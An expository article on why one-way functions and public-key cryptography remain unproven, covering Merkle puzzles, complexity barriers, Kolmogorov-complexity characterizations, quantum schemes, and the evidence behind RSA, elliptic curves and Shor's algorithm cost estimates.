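1. Alice makes *n* puzzles. Each hides a different random secret, and solving one takes up to *n* trials.
2. Bob picks one puzzle at random, solves it, and sends Alice a hash of the secret he found.
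3. Alice compares this hash with the hashes of all her secrets to see which one Bob has. They use that secret as their key.

Eve sees all the puzzles and Bob's hash, but doesn't know which puzzle he solved. She has to solve them one after another until she finds a secret that matches.

Suppose *n* is a billion and everyone can make a billion trials per second. Bob needs half a second on average. Eve has to solve about half the puzzles at half a second each, which takes nearly eight years. With a thousand computers, though, she finishes in three days. If each puzzle is 32 bytes, Alice has to send 32 gigabytes.

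Eve's work grows as *n*², while Alice's and Bob's grows only as *n*. Merkle pointed out that this gap becomes more useful as computers improve. If everybody's computer gets a thousand times faster, Alice and Bob can increase *n* a thousandfold without waiting longer, and Eve will take a thousand times as long. But to make Eve do about 2^128 trials, Alice would need 2^64 puzzles, which would take up nearly 600 million terabytes. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) concludes that a quadratic gap could be good enough on modern hardware, but that the amount of data probably makes Merkle's scheme impractical.

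A quantum computer could break Merkle's original protocol in about *n* steps using Grover's search algorithm, which would remove the gap between the attacker's work and the users' work. According to Barak and Mahmoody, later researchers designed a protocol that runs on ordinary computers and takes a quantum attacker about *n*^1.5 steps to break.

### Why black-box constructions can't do better

In *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations*, Impagliazzo and Rudich (1990) asked whether a cleverer protocol could turn any one-way function into secure key agreement. They gave Alice, Bob and Eve a black box that computes a random permutation. Anyone can ask for its value at any input, but nobody can see how it works, so the only way to invert it is to try inputs. No one-way function could be harder to invert. Even so, they proved that if P = NP, Eve can break every key-agreement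 protocol that uses the box.

The box helps Alice and Bob only if they both ask it about the same input and Eve does not, as in Merkle's scheme. Eve therefore makes up a run of Alice's program that fits the conversation so far, inventing the box's answers where she needs them. She then asks the real box every question in that run. She repeats this many times, for Bob as well as Alice, until she has very probably asked every question that both of them asked. After that, the box gives Alice and Bob no further advantage over her. If P = NP, she can produce the made-up runs efficiently.

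If Alice and Bob each ask *n* questions, Impagliazzo and Rudich's attack needs about *n*^6 log *n* questions. This left room for a protocol much better than Merkle's. Such a protocol might have been secure enough for many applications if it took the users a billion operations and the attacker 10^54. Barak and Mahmoody ruled it out with an attack that needs only about *n*² questions, so Merkle's scheme is the best possible of its kind, apart from constant factors.

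So any proof that gets secure key agreement from a one-way function, using the function only as a black box, would also prove P ≠ NP. Most cryptographic constructions use functions this way, including all those in this section that start from a one-way function. But the result doesn't show that key agreement is impossible without trapdoors. Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of one construction, an identification scheme, that uses the program code of *f* instead of treating it as a black box. A protocol can also use the structure of a particular function, as the Diffie–Hellman protocol does with the algebra of powers and remainders. As far as anyone knows, breaking Diffie–Hellman on an ordinary computer takes far more than *n*² steps, but Barak and Mahmoody note that the same algebra might help an attacker.

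### Five possible worlds

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds, each consistent with everything mathematicians have proved. Unconditional schemes, such as the one-time pad, work in all five.

| World | What is true there | What computational cryptography survives |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something almost as strong | None |
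| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average | Almost none |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | None known |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers can't agree on a key in public | Secret-key encryption, authentication tags, signatures, commitment, coin flipping by telephone |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a key in public | All of these and public-key encryption; with trapdoor functions, also oblivious transfer, electronic voting and almost any other joint computation |

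In Algorithmica, keeping the design of a cipher secret wouldn't help either. Impagliazzo argues that a general learning algorithm could work out an equivalent cipher from a few samples of plaintext and ciphertext. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it. Users could spend a week finding a hard problem to base a key on, but an attacker could solve it in a few weeks.

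Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of the five worlds. Hard problems are easy to generate there, so people can't solve many of the problems they care about, but they can't use this difficulty to keep secrets. Keeping a secret requires a hard problem whose solution the user already knows, and any program that generates such a pair does so from random bits. Without one-way functions, an attacker can work back from the problem to random bits that would have produced it, then rerun the program on those bits to get a solution. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes five situations, between Heuristica and Pessiland, in which powerful general learning algorithms exist, and finds that secure cryptography rules out all five.

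Minicrypt would be more familiar. Software companies could sign updates and banks could encrypt their customers' data, but a shopper and a website would need to already have a shared key to talk privately. Mobile operators already work this way, putting a secret key on each SIM card before handing it over. If two strangers each shared a key with the same trusted company, it could send them a key for talking to each other, but it could also read everything they said.

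Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, where public-key cryptography is possible, but he called its existence "fragile at best", because every scheme known in 1995 depended on problems related to factoring or discrete logarithms. Cryptographers have since built schemes on other problems, including lattice problems.

Impagliazzo's five worlds differ in which algorithms exist, and he assumes that the inhabitants know all of them, which real attackers don't. If P = NP, a polynomial-time method of finding AES-style keys already exists, and messages encrypted with those keys are safe only until somebody discovers it and makes it fast enough to run. Publishing a fast algorithm for one of the hardest problems in NP would show that we live in Algorithmica, but showing that we live in Minicrypt or Cryptomania would require a proof that no fast algorithm can invert a particular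 function.

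## Why has nobody proved that one-way functions exist?

Proving that a function is one-way requires ruling out every fast way to invert it. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Even a proof of P ≠ NP might not be enough, because it wouldn't show that random instances are hard. We could still be in Heuristica or Pessiland, two of Impagliazzo's hypothetical worlds, where short-key ciphers are impossible.

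### Hard in the worst case, easy on average

*3-SAT* is one of the hardest problems in NP. An instance is a formula made of clauses such as (x OR y OR NOT z), and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider random formulas with 1,000 times as many clauses as variables. Any given choice satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. With 100 variables and 100,000 clauses, the expected number of choices that satisfy the whole formula is

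2^100 × (7/8)^100,000 ≈ 2^−19,165

A program that always answers "no" without reading the formula is therefore right almost every time, even if no fast program solves 3-SAT on every formula.

Suppose instead that the program may sometimes answer "don't know" but must never be wrong. Liu and Pass note that nobody knows whether such a fast program exists for these formulas, and a conjecture by Uriel Feige implies that none does. The same random formulas may therefore be easy if errors are allowed and hard if they aren't. Cryptography needs problems that are hard even for programs that make errors, since an attacker can tolerate a few wrong answers.

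Even "fast on average" takes some care to define. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a program that takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, where it takes 2^n, so its average is about n² steps. On a machine that squares the number of steps, the average jumps to more than 2^n, although the program is still fast on all inputs but one. Levin's definition avoids this by requiring long runs to be rare, and longer ones to be rarer still.

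Levin also found an average-case counterpart to the hardest NP problems. Each instance consists of a program, an input and a time limit, and the problem is to decide whether some sequence of guesses makes the program accept in time. If this problem is easy on random instances, then every NP problem is easy on any instances that a fast program can generate. But nobody has shown that P ≠ NP would make it hard on random instances.

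### Four gates for each input bit

Most attempts to prove that a problem is hard count the gates in a circuit, where each gate computes one bit from two others. Chukhin (2026) explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that a program that takes T steps corresponds to a circuit of about T log T gates, so if some NP problem needed more than polynomially many gates, P and NP would differ.

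Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions need enormous circuits. For example, a function from 30 bits to one bit has a table of 2^30 entries, or about 1.07 billion bits. Describing a circuit of 20 million gates takes only about 1.05 billion bits, because each gate's operation and two inputs can be listed in about 52.5 bits. There are far fewer such descriptions than tables, so nearly every function from 30 bits to one bit needs more than 20 million gates.

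Shannon's argument doesn't identify any particular hard function, and the bounds proved for particular functions are tiny. Norbert Blum proved a bound of 3n gates for n input bits in 1984, and nobody improved on the 3 for over thirty years. Li and Yang proved about 3.1n in 2022. Mishra and Santhanam reported 3.5n in 2026, according to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026). According to *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026), Mishra and Santhanam have since raised it to about 4n, which is 120 gates for 30 input bits.

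Most of these bounds come from *gate elimination*. You fix one input of the circuit to 0 or 1 and remove the gates that are no longer needed. For example, an AND gate with one input fixed to 0 always outputs 0, so you can remove it and any AND gate it feeds. If you can always remove three gates by fixing one input, and a similar function remains each time, the original circuit had at least about 3n gates.

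Gate elimination seems to be near its limit. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) cites a proof that one formal version of the method can't prove bounds above 5n, and notes that no function in NP is known to need 10n gates. For 3-SAT, Yianni and Allahyar give a computer-checked proof of a lower bound of about 2.4 gates per bit of the formula's description, compared with the elementary bound of one gate per bit for their encoding.

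Researchers have proved much stronger bounds for weaker circuits. In a *constant-depth* circuit, gates can take any number of inputs, but a signal passes through only a fixed number of layers. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that a circuit with d layers needs about 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1. This was the best bound for any explicit function until 2026, when OpenAI published a slightly stronger one for three layers. Li and Zhong then raised the three-layer exponent to about √(n log n) in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026). That exponent would have to exceed n/log log n to prove anything new about more general circuits. With a million input bits, and ignoring constant factors, it would have to rise from about 4,500 to more than 230,000.

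### How a faster algorithm can prove a lower bound

Researchers can also look for hard functions outside NP, among problems that take far more time. The class E^NP contains the problems a program can solve in exponential time (2^O(n) steps) if it can get instant answers to NP questions. Until 2026, nobody could prove that even this class contains a problem needing more than a constant times n gates. The first such bound, of order n√(log n), follows from a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, OpenAI's reported refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

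It may seem odd that a fast algorithm can prove that something is hard. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, set out the argument:

1. Take a problem whose solutions provably take more than 2^(n/2) steps to check, and write it as an exponentially long 3-SAT formula whose clauses a small circuit can list.
2. Suppose that another small circuit could compute every bit of a satisfying assignment. A checker could then guess that circuit instead of the whole assignment.
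3. Use the fast algorithm to count the clauses that the guessed assignment violates. If the count is zero, the formula is satisfiable.

This takes fewer than 2^(n/2) steps, which contradicts the first step of the proof. So the assignment has no small circuit, and computing its bits is a hard problem in E^NP. The new bound applies only at infinitely many input lengths, and it depends on OpenAI's algorithm. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that three leading researchers were helping to arrange an independent review of the algorithm.

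Chukhin and colleagues prove that at least one of two much stronger statements is true, but not which one. The first is that the exponential-time counterpart of NP contains a problem that needs about half as many gates as the hardest functions. The second is that a version of the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP holds. Neither is known to imply P ≠ NP.

### Proofs that treat programs as black boxes

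Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that a large family of techniques can't settle P versus NP. Suppose every program gets access to the same *oracle*, a device that answers questions of one fixed kind in a single step. Many proofs remain valid, because they rely only on running programs and comparing the outputs. Such proofs *relativize*, including the proof that programs can solve more problems if they have more time.

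Baker, Gill and Solovay built one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them differ. The first answers any question that a program could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes all of NP. For each length n, the second marks either one n-bit string or none, and the problem is to decide whether a marked string exists. Anyone can check a guess with one question, so the problem is in NP. But a program that asks a million questions about 100-bit strings has about one chance in 10^24 of finding the marked one.

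No relativizing proof can show that P ≠ NP, because P = NP with the first oracle, or that P = NP, because P ≠ NP with the second. The first oracle also makes every function easy to invert, so a proof that one-way functions exist can't relativize either.

Around 1990, researchers found a way to use the programs' inner workings in proofs. They turned AND and NOT into arithmetic, as in the group computations on shares, and evaluated the resulting polynomials at numbers other than 0 and 1. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points (which is also why Carter and Wegman's tags are hard to forge), so a few random evaluations can expose a false claim about an exponentially long calculation. This technique produced major theorems that don't relativize.

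Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that the arithmetic technique isn't enough to settle P versus NP. They allowed some programs to query a low-degree polynomial that matches the oracle on 0s and 1s. Proofs based on the arithmetic technique generally remain valid in this setting, or *algebrize*, but whether P equals NP still depends on the oracle. For example, the polynomial doesn't help a fast program find the marked string, because too many polynomials fit the values the program has time to look up. A proof of P ≠ NP therefore needs some technique that doesn't algebrize.

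### Natural proofs

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a different barrier in 1994, and this one comes from cryptography itself. They noticed that proofs of circuit lower bounds usually contain a test that separates hard functions from easy ones. The test takes a function's complete table, which has 2^n entries for n input bits. Razborov and Rudich call it *natural* if it meets these conditions:

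- A program can run the test in time polynomial in the size of the table.
- The test accepts a reasonable share of all functions, at least one in some polynomial of the table size.

The test is *useful* if it rejects every function that has a small circuit. Showing that it accepts a function *f* therefore proves that *f* has no small circuit.

The proof that parity is hard for constant-depth circuits works this way. If you fix most of the inputs of such a circuit at random, its output usually stops depending on the rest. So the test accepts a function if you can't make it constant by fixing, say, 24 of its 30 inputs. Parity passes because flipping any unfixed input changes its output. A random function almost always passes too. There are about 10^13 ways to choose and fix the 24 inputs. Each leaves 64 table entries, which are all equal with probability 2^−63, so the chance that any of these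 ways makes the function constant is about one in a million. Checking 10^13 cases is also feasible for a table with a billion entries.

Suppose somebody found a natural test that works against general circuits. It might, for example, accept one random function in ten and reject every function of 30 bits that has a circuit of under a million gates. An attacker could use it to tell AES from a random function. The attacker gets AES to encrypt a billion blocks that differ in only 30 bits and writes down the first bit of each ciphertext. These bits form the table of a function of 30 bits, which the test always rejects because AES has a circuit of some tens of thousands of gates. The attacker repeats this with 100 different sets of blocks. If the tables came from a truly random function, the test would accept at least one, except with a probability of about one in 38,000. Even if the test takes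 2^60 steps, the square of the table size, the whole attack takes about 2^67 steps. Cryptographers expect that telling AES from a random function takes vastly more work.

Razborov and Rudich's theorem covers all input sizes and assumes that some pseudorandom functions with k-bit keys resist attackers who run for 2^(k^ε) steps, for some fixed ε above zero. If k is a large enough power of n, such a function on n-bit inputs withstands more steps than any natural test takes. The function still has a circuit of polynomial size, so a useful test would have to reject it while accepting many random functions, which would break it. Therefore, if these pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that any function needs more than polynomially many gates.

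For some problems, the conclusion holds without any unproven assumption. Razborov and Rudich showed that no natural proof can establish an exponential lower bound for discrete logarithms, the problem behind Diffie–Hellman. If discrete logarithms were that hard, they could be used to build pseudorandom functions. The test in the proof would break those functions, which would give an algorithm for discrete logarithms that contradicts the lower bound.

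One way around the barrier is to use a property that few functions have, but that isn't easy because hardness itself is common. Suppose *f* needs a million gates, and pick a random function *g*. Since *f* = *g* ⊕ (*f* ⊕ *g*), at least one of *g* and *f* ⊕ *g* needs about half a million gates. Both are random functions, so at least half of all functions need about that many. In 2010, Ryan Williams avoided the problem by turning fast algorithms into lower bounds, a method that concerns one specially built function. He applied it to constant-depth circuits with extra gates that count modulo a fixed number, and showed that they can't solve every problem in the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Nobody has extended the method to prove a superpolynomial bound for general circuits and a problem in NP.

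### Could cryptography rest on P ≠ NP alone?

Cryptographers would already gain a lot if they could derive a one-way function from the assumption that P ≠ NP. They would need a reduction that solves 3-SAT on *every* formula by calling a program that inverts the function on *most* random inputs. Several results suggest that simple reductions can't do this.

Bogdanov and Trevisan trace these results back to Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow, who studied *non-adaptive* reductions in 1993. Such a reduction must fix all its questions before it receives any answers. Feigenbaum and Fortnow also required each question to look like a random instance, whatever formula the reduction started from. Bogdanov and Trevisan removed that requirement in 2003. Their result covers any non-adaptive reduction from an NP-complete problem to an average-case problem in NP, as long as the reduction works with every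 program that solves the average-case problem.

These reductions would have an implausible consequence, which is easiest to see in Feigenbaum and Fortnow's case. Suppose you want to convince a sceptic that a formula has no solution. The sceptic runs the reduction many times and sends you the questions it generates. You have to supply a solution with every "yes", so you can only lie by answering "no". But if the sceptic knows that 30% of random instances have solutions, about 300 out of 1,000 questions should get a "yes", and too many false answers would make the count noticeably low. The sceptic can therefore trust the reduction's answer. So every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability that is easy to check, given some fixed information such as the 30%. Most complexity theorists think this is false, because it would collapse the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series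 of ever-larger classes built on top of NP.

In 2006, Adi Akavia, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Dana Moshkovitz ruled out non-adaptive reductions to inverting a one-way function, with a simpler proof that doesn't need the fixed information. They also claimed a result about *adaptive* reductions, which can choose each question after seeing earlier answers, but only for functions where one can check how many inputs lead to a given output. They withdrew this claim in 2010 because of a gap in the proof, and Andrej Bogdanov and Christina Brzuska proved it in 2015.

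An adaptive reduction to some other kind of function is still possible, and so is a reduction that examines the inverter's code instead of only querying it. All these results also assume that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of unsatisfiability, which nobody has proved.

### Measuring how far a string can be compressed

Liu and Pass showed that the question of whether one-way functions exist is equivalent to a question about a single natural problem. The *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. A very short program can output a million repetitions of "01", but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves.

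K^t is *mildly hard on average* if, for some polynomial p, every fast program gets K^t wrong on at least a 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings once n is large enough. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average. This holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n, where ε is any fixed positive number.

A one-way function can be built from K^t as follows. The function takes a length ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ together with the result. Anyone who can invert it can find K^t(x) by trying to invert it on (1, x), (2, x) and so on, stopping at the first length that works. So if K^t is mildly hard to compute, the function is at least weakly one-way, and Yao's method turns it into a strongly one-way function.

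The other direction uses pseudorandom generators. A string that a generator stretched from a short seed has a short program, made up of the generator and the seed, while a random string almost never does. An algorithm that always computed K^t correctly could therefore tell the two apart. But an algorithm that is only usually right could fail on the generator's outputs. If a generator stretches 128 bits to 1,000, its outputs make up at most one in 2^872 of all 1,000-bit strings, so the algorithm could get every one of them wrong with almost no effect on its error rate. Liu and Pass solved this with a generator that adds only a few bits and loses little of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that the algorithm can't be wrong on nearly all of them.

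K^t is easy to estimate fairly well. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits, so a program that just outputs the string's length is almost always close. Liu and Pass show that any fast program that succeeds slightly more often than this guess could be used to break every one-way function.

The theorem doesn't prove that K^t is hard, and the hardness it needs is still average-case. A 2021 follow-up by the same two researchers showed how much is missing, using Levin's related measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Computing it is mildly hard for fast programs that never err, but may answer "don't know", exactly when such programs can't solve every exponential-time problem. It is mildly hard for fast programs that may give wrong answers exactly when one-way functions exist. The first condition is a much weaker assumption than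 the second, yet for this problem they differ only in whether the program may make mistakes.

Ilango, Ren and Santhanam later extended the equivalence from uniformly random strings to strings that any fast program can generate, according to *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026). In 2023, Shuichi Hirahara found the first characterization of one-way functions in terms of worst-case hardness. He proved that they exist if and only if NP is hard in the worst case and it is NP-hard to approximate a more general kind of Kolmogorov complexity. A proof of the second condition would reduce the question to whether NP is hard in the worst case, but nobody has found one.

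### Quantum cryptography without one-way functions

Quantum computers might make some computational cryptography possible even if P = NP. An attacker who uses P = NP to find a key has to write the problem down in ordinary bits. A general state of 100 *qubits*, the quantum counterpart of bits, takes more than 10^30 numbers to describe. The attacker can't read these numbers, because measuring the state yields at most 100 bits and destroys the state.

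William Kretschmer showed in 2021 that this difference could matter. He studied *pseudorandom states*, which a quantum computer can prepare quickly from a short key but no feasible attacker can tell from random states, even with many copies. He built an oracle with which such states exist even though quantum computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2023, Kretschmer, Luowen Qian, Makrand Sinha and Avishay Tal built an oracle with which P = NP, yet some states still look random to an attacker who has a single copy. Such states let two parties who distrust each other make commitments by exchanging quantum messages. A year later, Kretschmer, Qian and Tal found an oracle with which P = NP, yet users with quantum computers can still encrypt with public keys and sign messages while sending only ordinary messages.

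These results show that no proof that relativizes can derive ordinary one-way functions from these quantum schemes. Like Baker, Gill and Solovay's oracles, they leave open which situation we are in.

Researchers are now looking for the quantum counterpart of a one-way function. One candidate is the *one-way puzzle*, in which a quantum computer generates a puzzle and its solution, both as ordinary bits, and no feasible attacker can solve the puzzle. Unlike with a one-way function, checking a solution may take exponential time, so P = NP wouldn't necessarily help the attacker. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* argues that one-way puzzles are equivalent to the average-case hardness of a quantum version of K^t. Dakshita Khurana and Kabir Tomer showed in 2024 that such puzzles exist if two conjectures hold, namely that quantum computers can't solve the hardest counting problems and that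 estimating the output probabilities of random quantum circuits is as hard as those problems.

These quantum schemes need unproven assumptions too. Kretschmer showed that pseudorandom states can't exist if quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in PP, a class that contains NP and includes problems such as deciding whether most ways of assigning true or false to a formula's variables satisfy it. Nobody has proved that quantum computers can't do this.

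## Which problems does deployed cryptography rest on, and how good is the evidence?

Nobody can prove that any function is one-way, so designers choose problems that many people have tried and failed to solve quickly. A typical web connection relies on several of them. The two ends agree on a key using elliptic curves, often together with a lattice scheme. They check signatures that depend on elliptic curves or factoring, and they encrypt the traffic with a cipher such as AES.

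### Factoring and RSA

An RSA public key consists of an exponent *e* and a number *N*, which is the product of two secret primes. The sender encrypts a message *m* by computing *m*^*e* mod *N*. If *N* is 3,233, as in the earlier example, and *e* is 17, the message 65 becomes 2,790. The key's owner can use the two primes to compute another exponent, 2,753, that turns 2,790 back into 65.

Factoring *N* therefore breaks RSA. But an attacker only needs the 17th root of 2,790 modulo 3,233, and nobody has proved that finding such roots is as hard as factoring. In 1998, Dan Boneh and Ramarathnam Venkatesan gave evidence that it may be easier when *e* is small. They studied a common algebraic kind of reduction, which uses a program that breaks RSA to factor *N*, and showed how to turn any such reduction into a fast factoring method that doesn't need the program. So no such reduction exists unless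 factoring is easy. In 2009, Divesh Aggarwal and Ueli Maurer showed that the two problems are equally hard for programs that only add, subtract, multiply and divide modulo *N*, but a real attacker may use other operations.

Michael Rabin closed this gap in 1979 with a cipher that squares the message modulo *N*. Anyone who can extract square roots modulo *N* can also factor *N*. Take *N* = 77, and suppose you have a program that finds square roots modulo 77:

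1. Pick a random number, say 10, and square it. 10² = 100, which is 23 modulo 77.
2. Give the program 23. It has four square roots modulo 77, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the program returns one of them.
3. Suppose you get 32. Since 32² and 10² are equal modulo 77, their difference, (32 − 10) × (32 + 10) = 22 × 42, is a multiple of 77. Neither 22 nor 42 is a multiple of 77 by itself, so each contains one of the primes. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11.

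If the program returns 10 or 67 (which is −10), you learn nothing and start again with another number. The input 23 is the same whichever of its roots you started from, so each try succeeds half the time. Even a program that works on 1% of squares would let you find the factors after about 200 tries.

This doesn't work for RSA because 2,790 has only one 17th root modulo 3,233, so the program would return the number you started with. Rabin's proof also gives an attack on the plain form of his cipher. Anyone who can get the owner to decrypt chosen ciphertexts can square a number, have the owner decrypt the square, and use the root that comes back to factor the key.

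Rabin's proof still assumes that factoring is hard, and P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough to prove that it is. If you ask whether *N* has a factor below some limit, a list of its prime factors proves either a yes or a no. The hardest NP problems probably don't have short proofs for both answers, so factoring is unlikely to be one of them.

The best factoring methods also look for two different square roots of the same number. To factor 1,649, for example, one can start with 41² and 43², which are 32 and 200 modulo 1,649. Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but both have only small prime factors, and their product is 6,400 = 80². Since 41 × 43 is 114 modulo 1,649, the numbers 114 and 80 have the same square modulo 1,649. Their difference, 34, shares the factor 17 with 1,649.

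The *number field sieve* applies this idea with more advanced algebra, which keeps the numbers smaller and makes it likelier that their prime factors are small. Leaving out a correction that shrinks as *N* grows, it takes about

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. For a 2,048-bit *N* this comes to about 2^117. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) gives a more careful estimate of 2^112, which is why NIST rates RSA-2048 at 112 bits.

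In February 2020, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues set a record by factoring RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number. The computation would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. By the formula for the sieve's running time, a 2,048-bit number would take more than 200 billion times as much work. Researchers have made the sieve much faster in practice since the early 1990s, but by 2025 they had published no substantial improvement to the formula. This is good evidence that the sieve is near its limits, and weaker evidence that no better method exists.

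### Discrete logarithms and elliptic curves

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number *s* and the public key is a point *Q* = *sG*. The points are pairs (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b* modulo a prime, and there is a rule for adding them. *G* is a fixed public point, and *sG* means *G* added to itself *s* times. The user can compute *sG* by repeated doubling in a few hundred steps, even when *s* has 256 bits. The attacker knows *G* and *Q* and must find *s*, the *discrete logarithm* of *Q*.

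An attacker can find *s* without trying every value. If *s* is between 0 and 99, the attacker can list 0*G*, 1*G*, up to 9*G*, then keep subtracting 10*G* from *Q* until the result is on the list. If *s* is 47, four subtractions leave 7*G*. This method takes at most about 20 steps instead of 100. The work grows as the square root of the number of possible keys, so a 256-bit curve gives about 128 bits of security.

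Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that no *generic* algorithm can do substantially better. A generic algorithm can add, subtract and compare points but can't use their coordinates. Every point it computes has the form *aQ* + *bG* for known *a* and *b*, which equals (*as* + *b*)*G*. It gets information about *s* only when two different expressions give the same point. If the curve has a prime number *p* of points, each pair of expressions matches for at most one of the *p* possible values of *s*. After *k* steps there are about *k*²/2 pairs, so the chance of any match is at most about *k*²/(2*p*). For 2^100 steps on a 256-bit curve, this bound is about 2^−57.

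Shoup's proof needs no hardness assumption, but it covers only attackers who ignore the points' coordinates, and real attackers don't have to. If we replace the points with ordinary numbers added modulo *p*, the proof still applies to generic algorithms, yet anyone can find *s* by dividing *Q* by *G*. In the original Diffie–Hellman system, which uses powers modulo a prime, attackers can use a version of the number field sieve, which breaks numbers into small prime factors. Nobody knows a comparable way to break up points on a well-chosen elliptic curve. Some special curves have fast attacks, and standards exclude them. The evidence that the remaining curves are secure is that decades of searching have found no attack that makes much use of their coordinates.

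On any one curve, the hardest keys are no harder to break than random ones. Daniel J. Bernstein gives the argument in *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026). An attacker who wants the logarithm *s* of *Q* can add *rG* for a random *r*, find the logarithm of the sum, *s* + *r*, and subtract *r*. A program that solves 1% of random instances would therefore break any key on the curve after about 100 tries. The same is true of RSA messages encrypted under a single key, because the attacker can multiply a ciphertext by *r*^*e*. But nobody knows how to use a program that breaks some RSA keys to break all the others.

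### Shor's algorithm and what it would cost to run

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could solve both problems in polynomial time. His factoring method also finds two square roots of the same number. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat every 30 steps, so 2^30 is 1. The halfway value, 2^15, is 43, so 43² is also 1. The numbers 43 and 1 are therefore both square roots of 1, and their difference, 42, shares the factor 7 with 77. If the cycle length is odd or the halfway value is −1, you try another number in place of 2.

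For a 2,048-bit *N*, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer can put a register into a *superposition* of all the exponents and compute the corresponding powers together. Measuring the result directly would give just one random power, so Shor's algorithm first applies a *quantum Fourier transform*, which cancels most outcomes that don't fit the cycle length. The measured number is close to a multiple of the register's size divided by the cycle length, and an ordinary computer can work out the cycle length from it.

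For elliptic curves, the quantum computer evaluates *aG* + *bQ*. Raising *b* by 1 and lowering *a* by *s* leaves the point unchanged, so the repeating pattern reveals *s*. Shoup's bound counts operations on one point at a time, so it doesn't rule this out. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a version of the theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with explicit success probabilities for RSA-2048 and a standard 256-bit curve.

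The uncertainty is in the hardware. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a machine must spread each *logical* qubit of the algorithm over many physical ones. The *surface code*, the usual method for a flat grid of qubits, uses 1,249 physical qubits per logical qubit at a typical level of error protection. The algorithm's *Toffoli gates*, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1, also add greatly to the resources required.

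Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, reduced this to under a million with the same hardware assumptions, although the computation would take up to a week. The main saving comes from never storing a 2,048-bit number. The circuit computes remainders modulo about 21,000 small primes, one prime at a time, and adds their contributions to an approximate total that fits in 33 qubits. It also packs idle qubits into denser storage, but it needs about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, roughly twice as many as before.

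Several papers in 2026 lowered the qubit estimate further by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) uses codes that store many logical qubits in one block but need connections between qubits that aren't neighbours. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine in which lasers move single atoms. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, 2026) assumes superconducting qubits that suppress one of the two main kinds of error. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary grid but considers attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography.

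| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Flat grid |
| Webster and colleagues | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Longer connections |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
| Pappalardo | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits without bit-flips |
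| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Flat grid |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | About 10 days | Movable atoms |
| Pappalardo | 256-bit curve | At most 30,000 | 1 hour | Cat qubits without bit-flips |

The lowest qubit estimates require the most careful reading. Cain and colleagues' estimate of 10,000 qubits is for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography. Their smallest machines for RSA-2048 have 11,000 to 14,000 qubits, and Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, calculate that these would take between 28 and 121 years. Pappalardo's estimate rises from 22,593 qubits to about 45,000 if a bit-flip occurs about once an hour. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, the company behind the design has achieved an average of 44 minutes between bit-flips.

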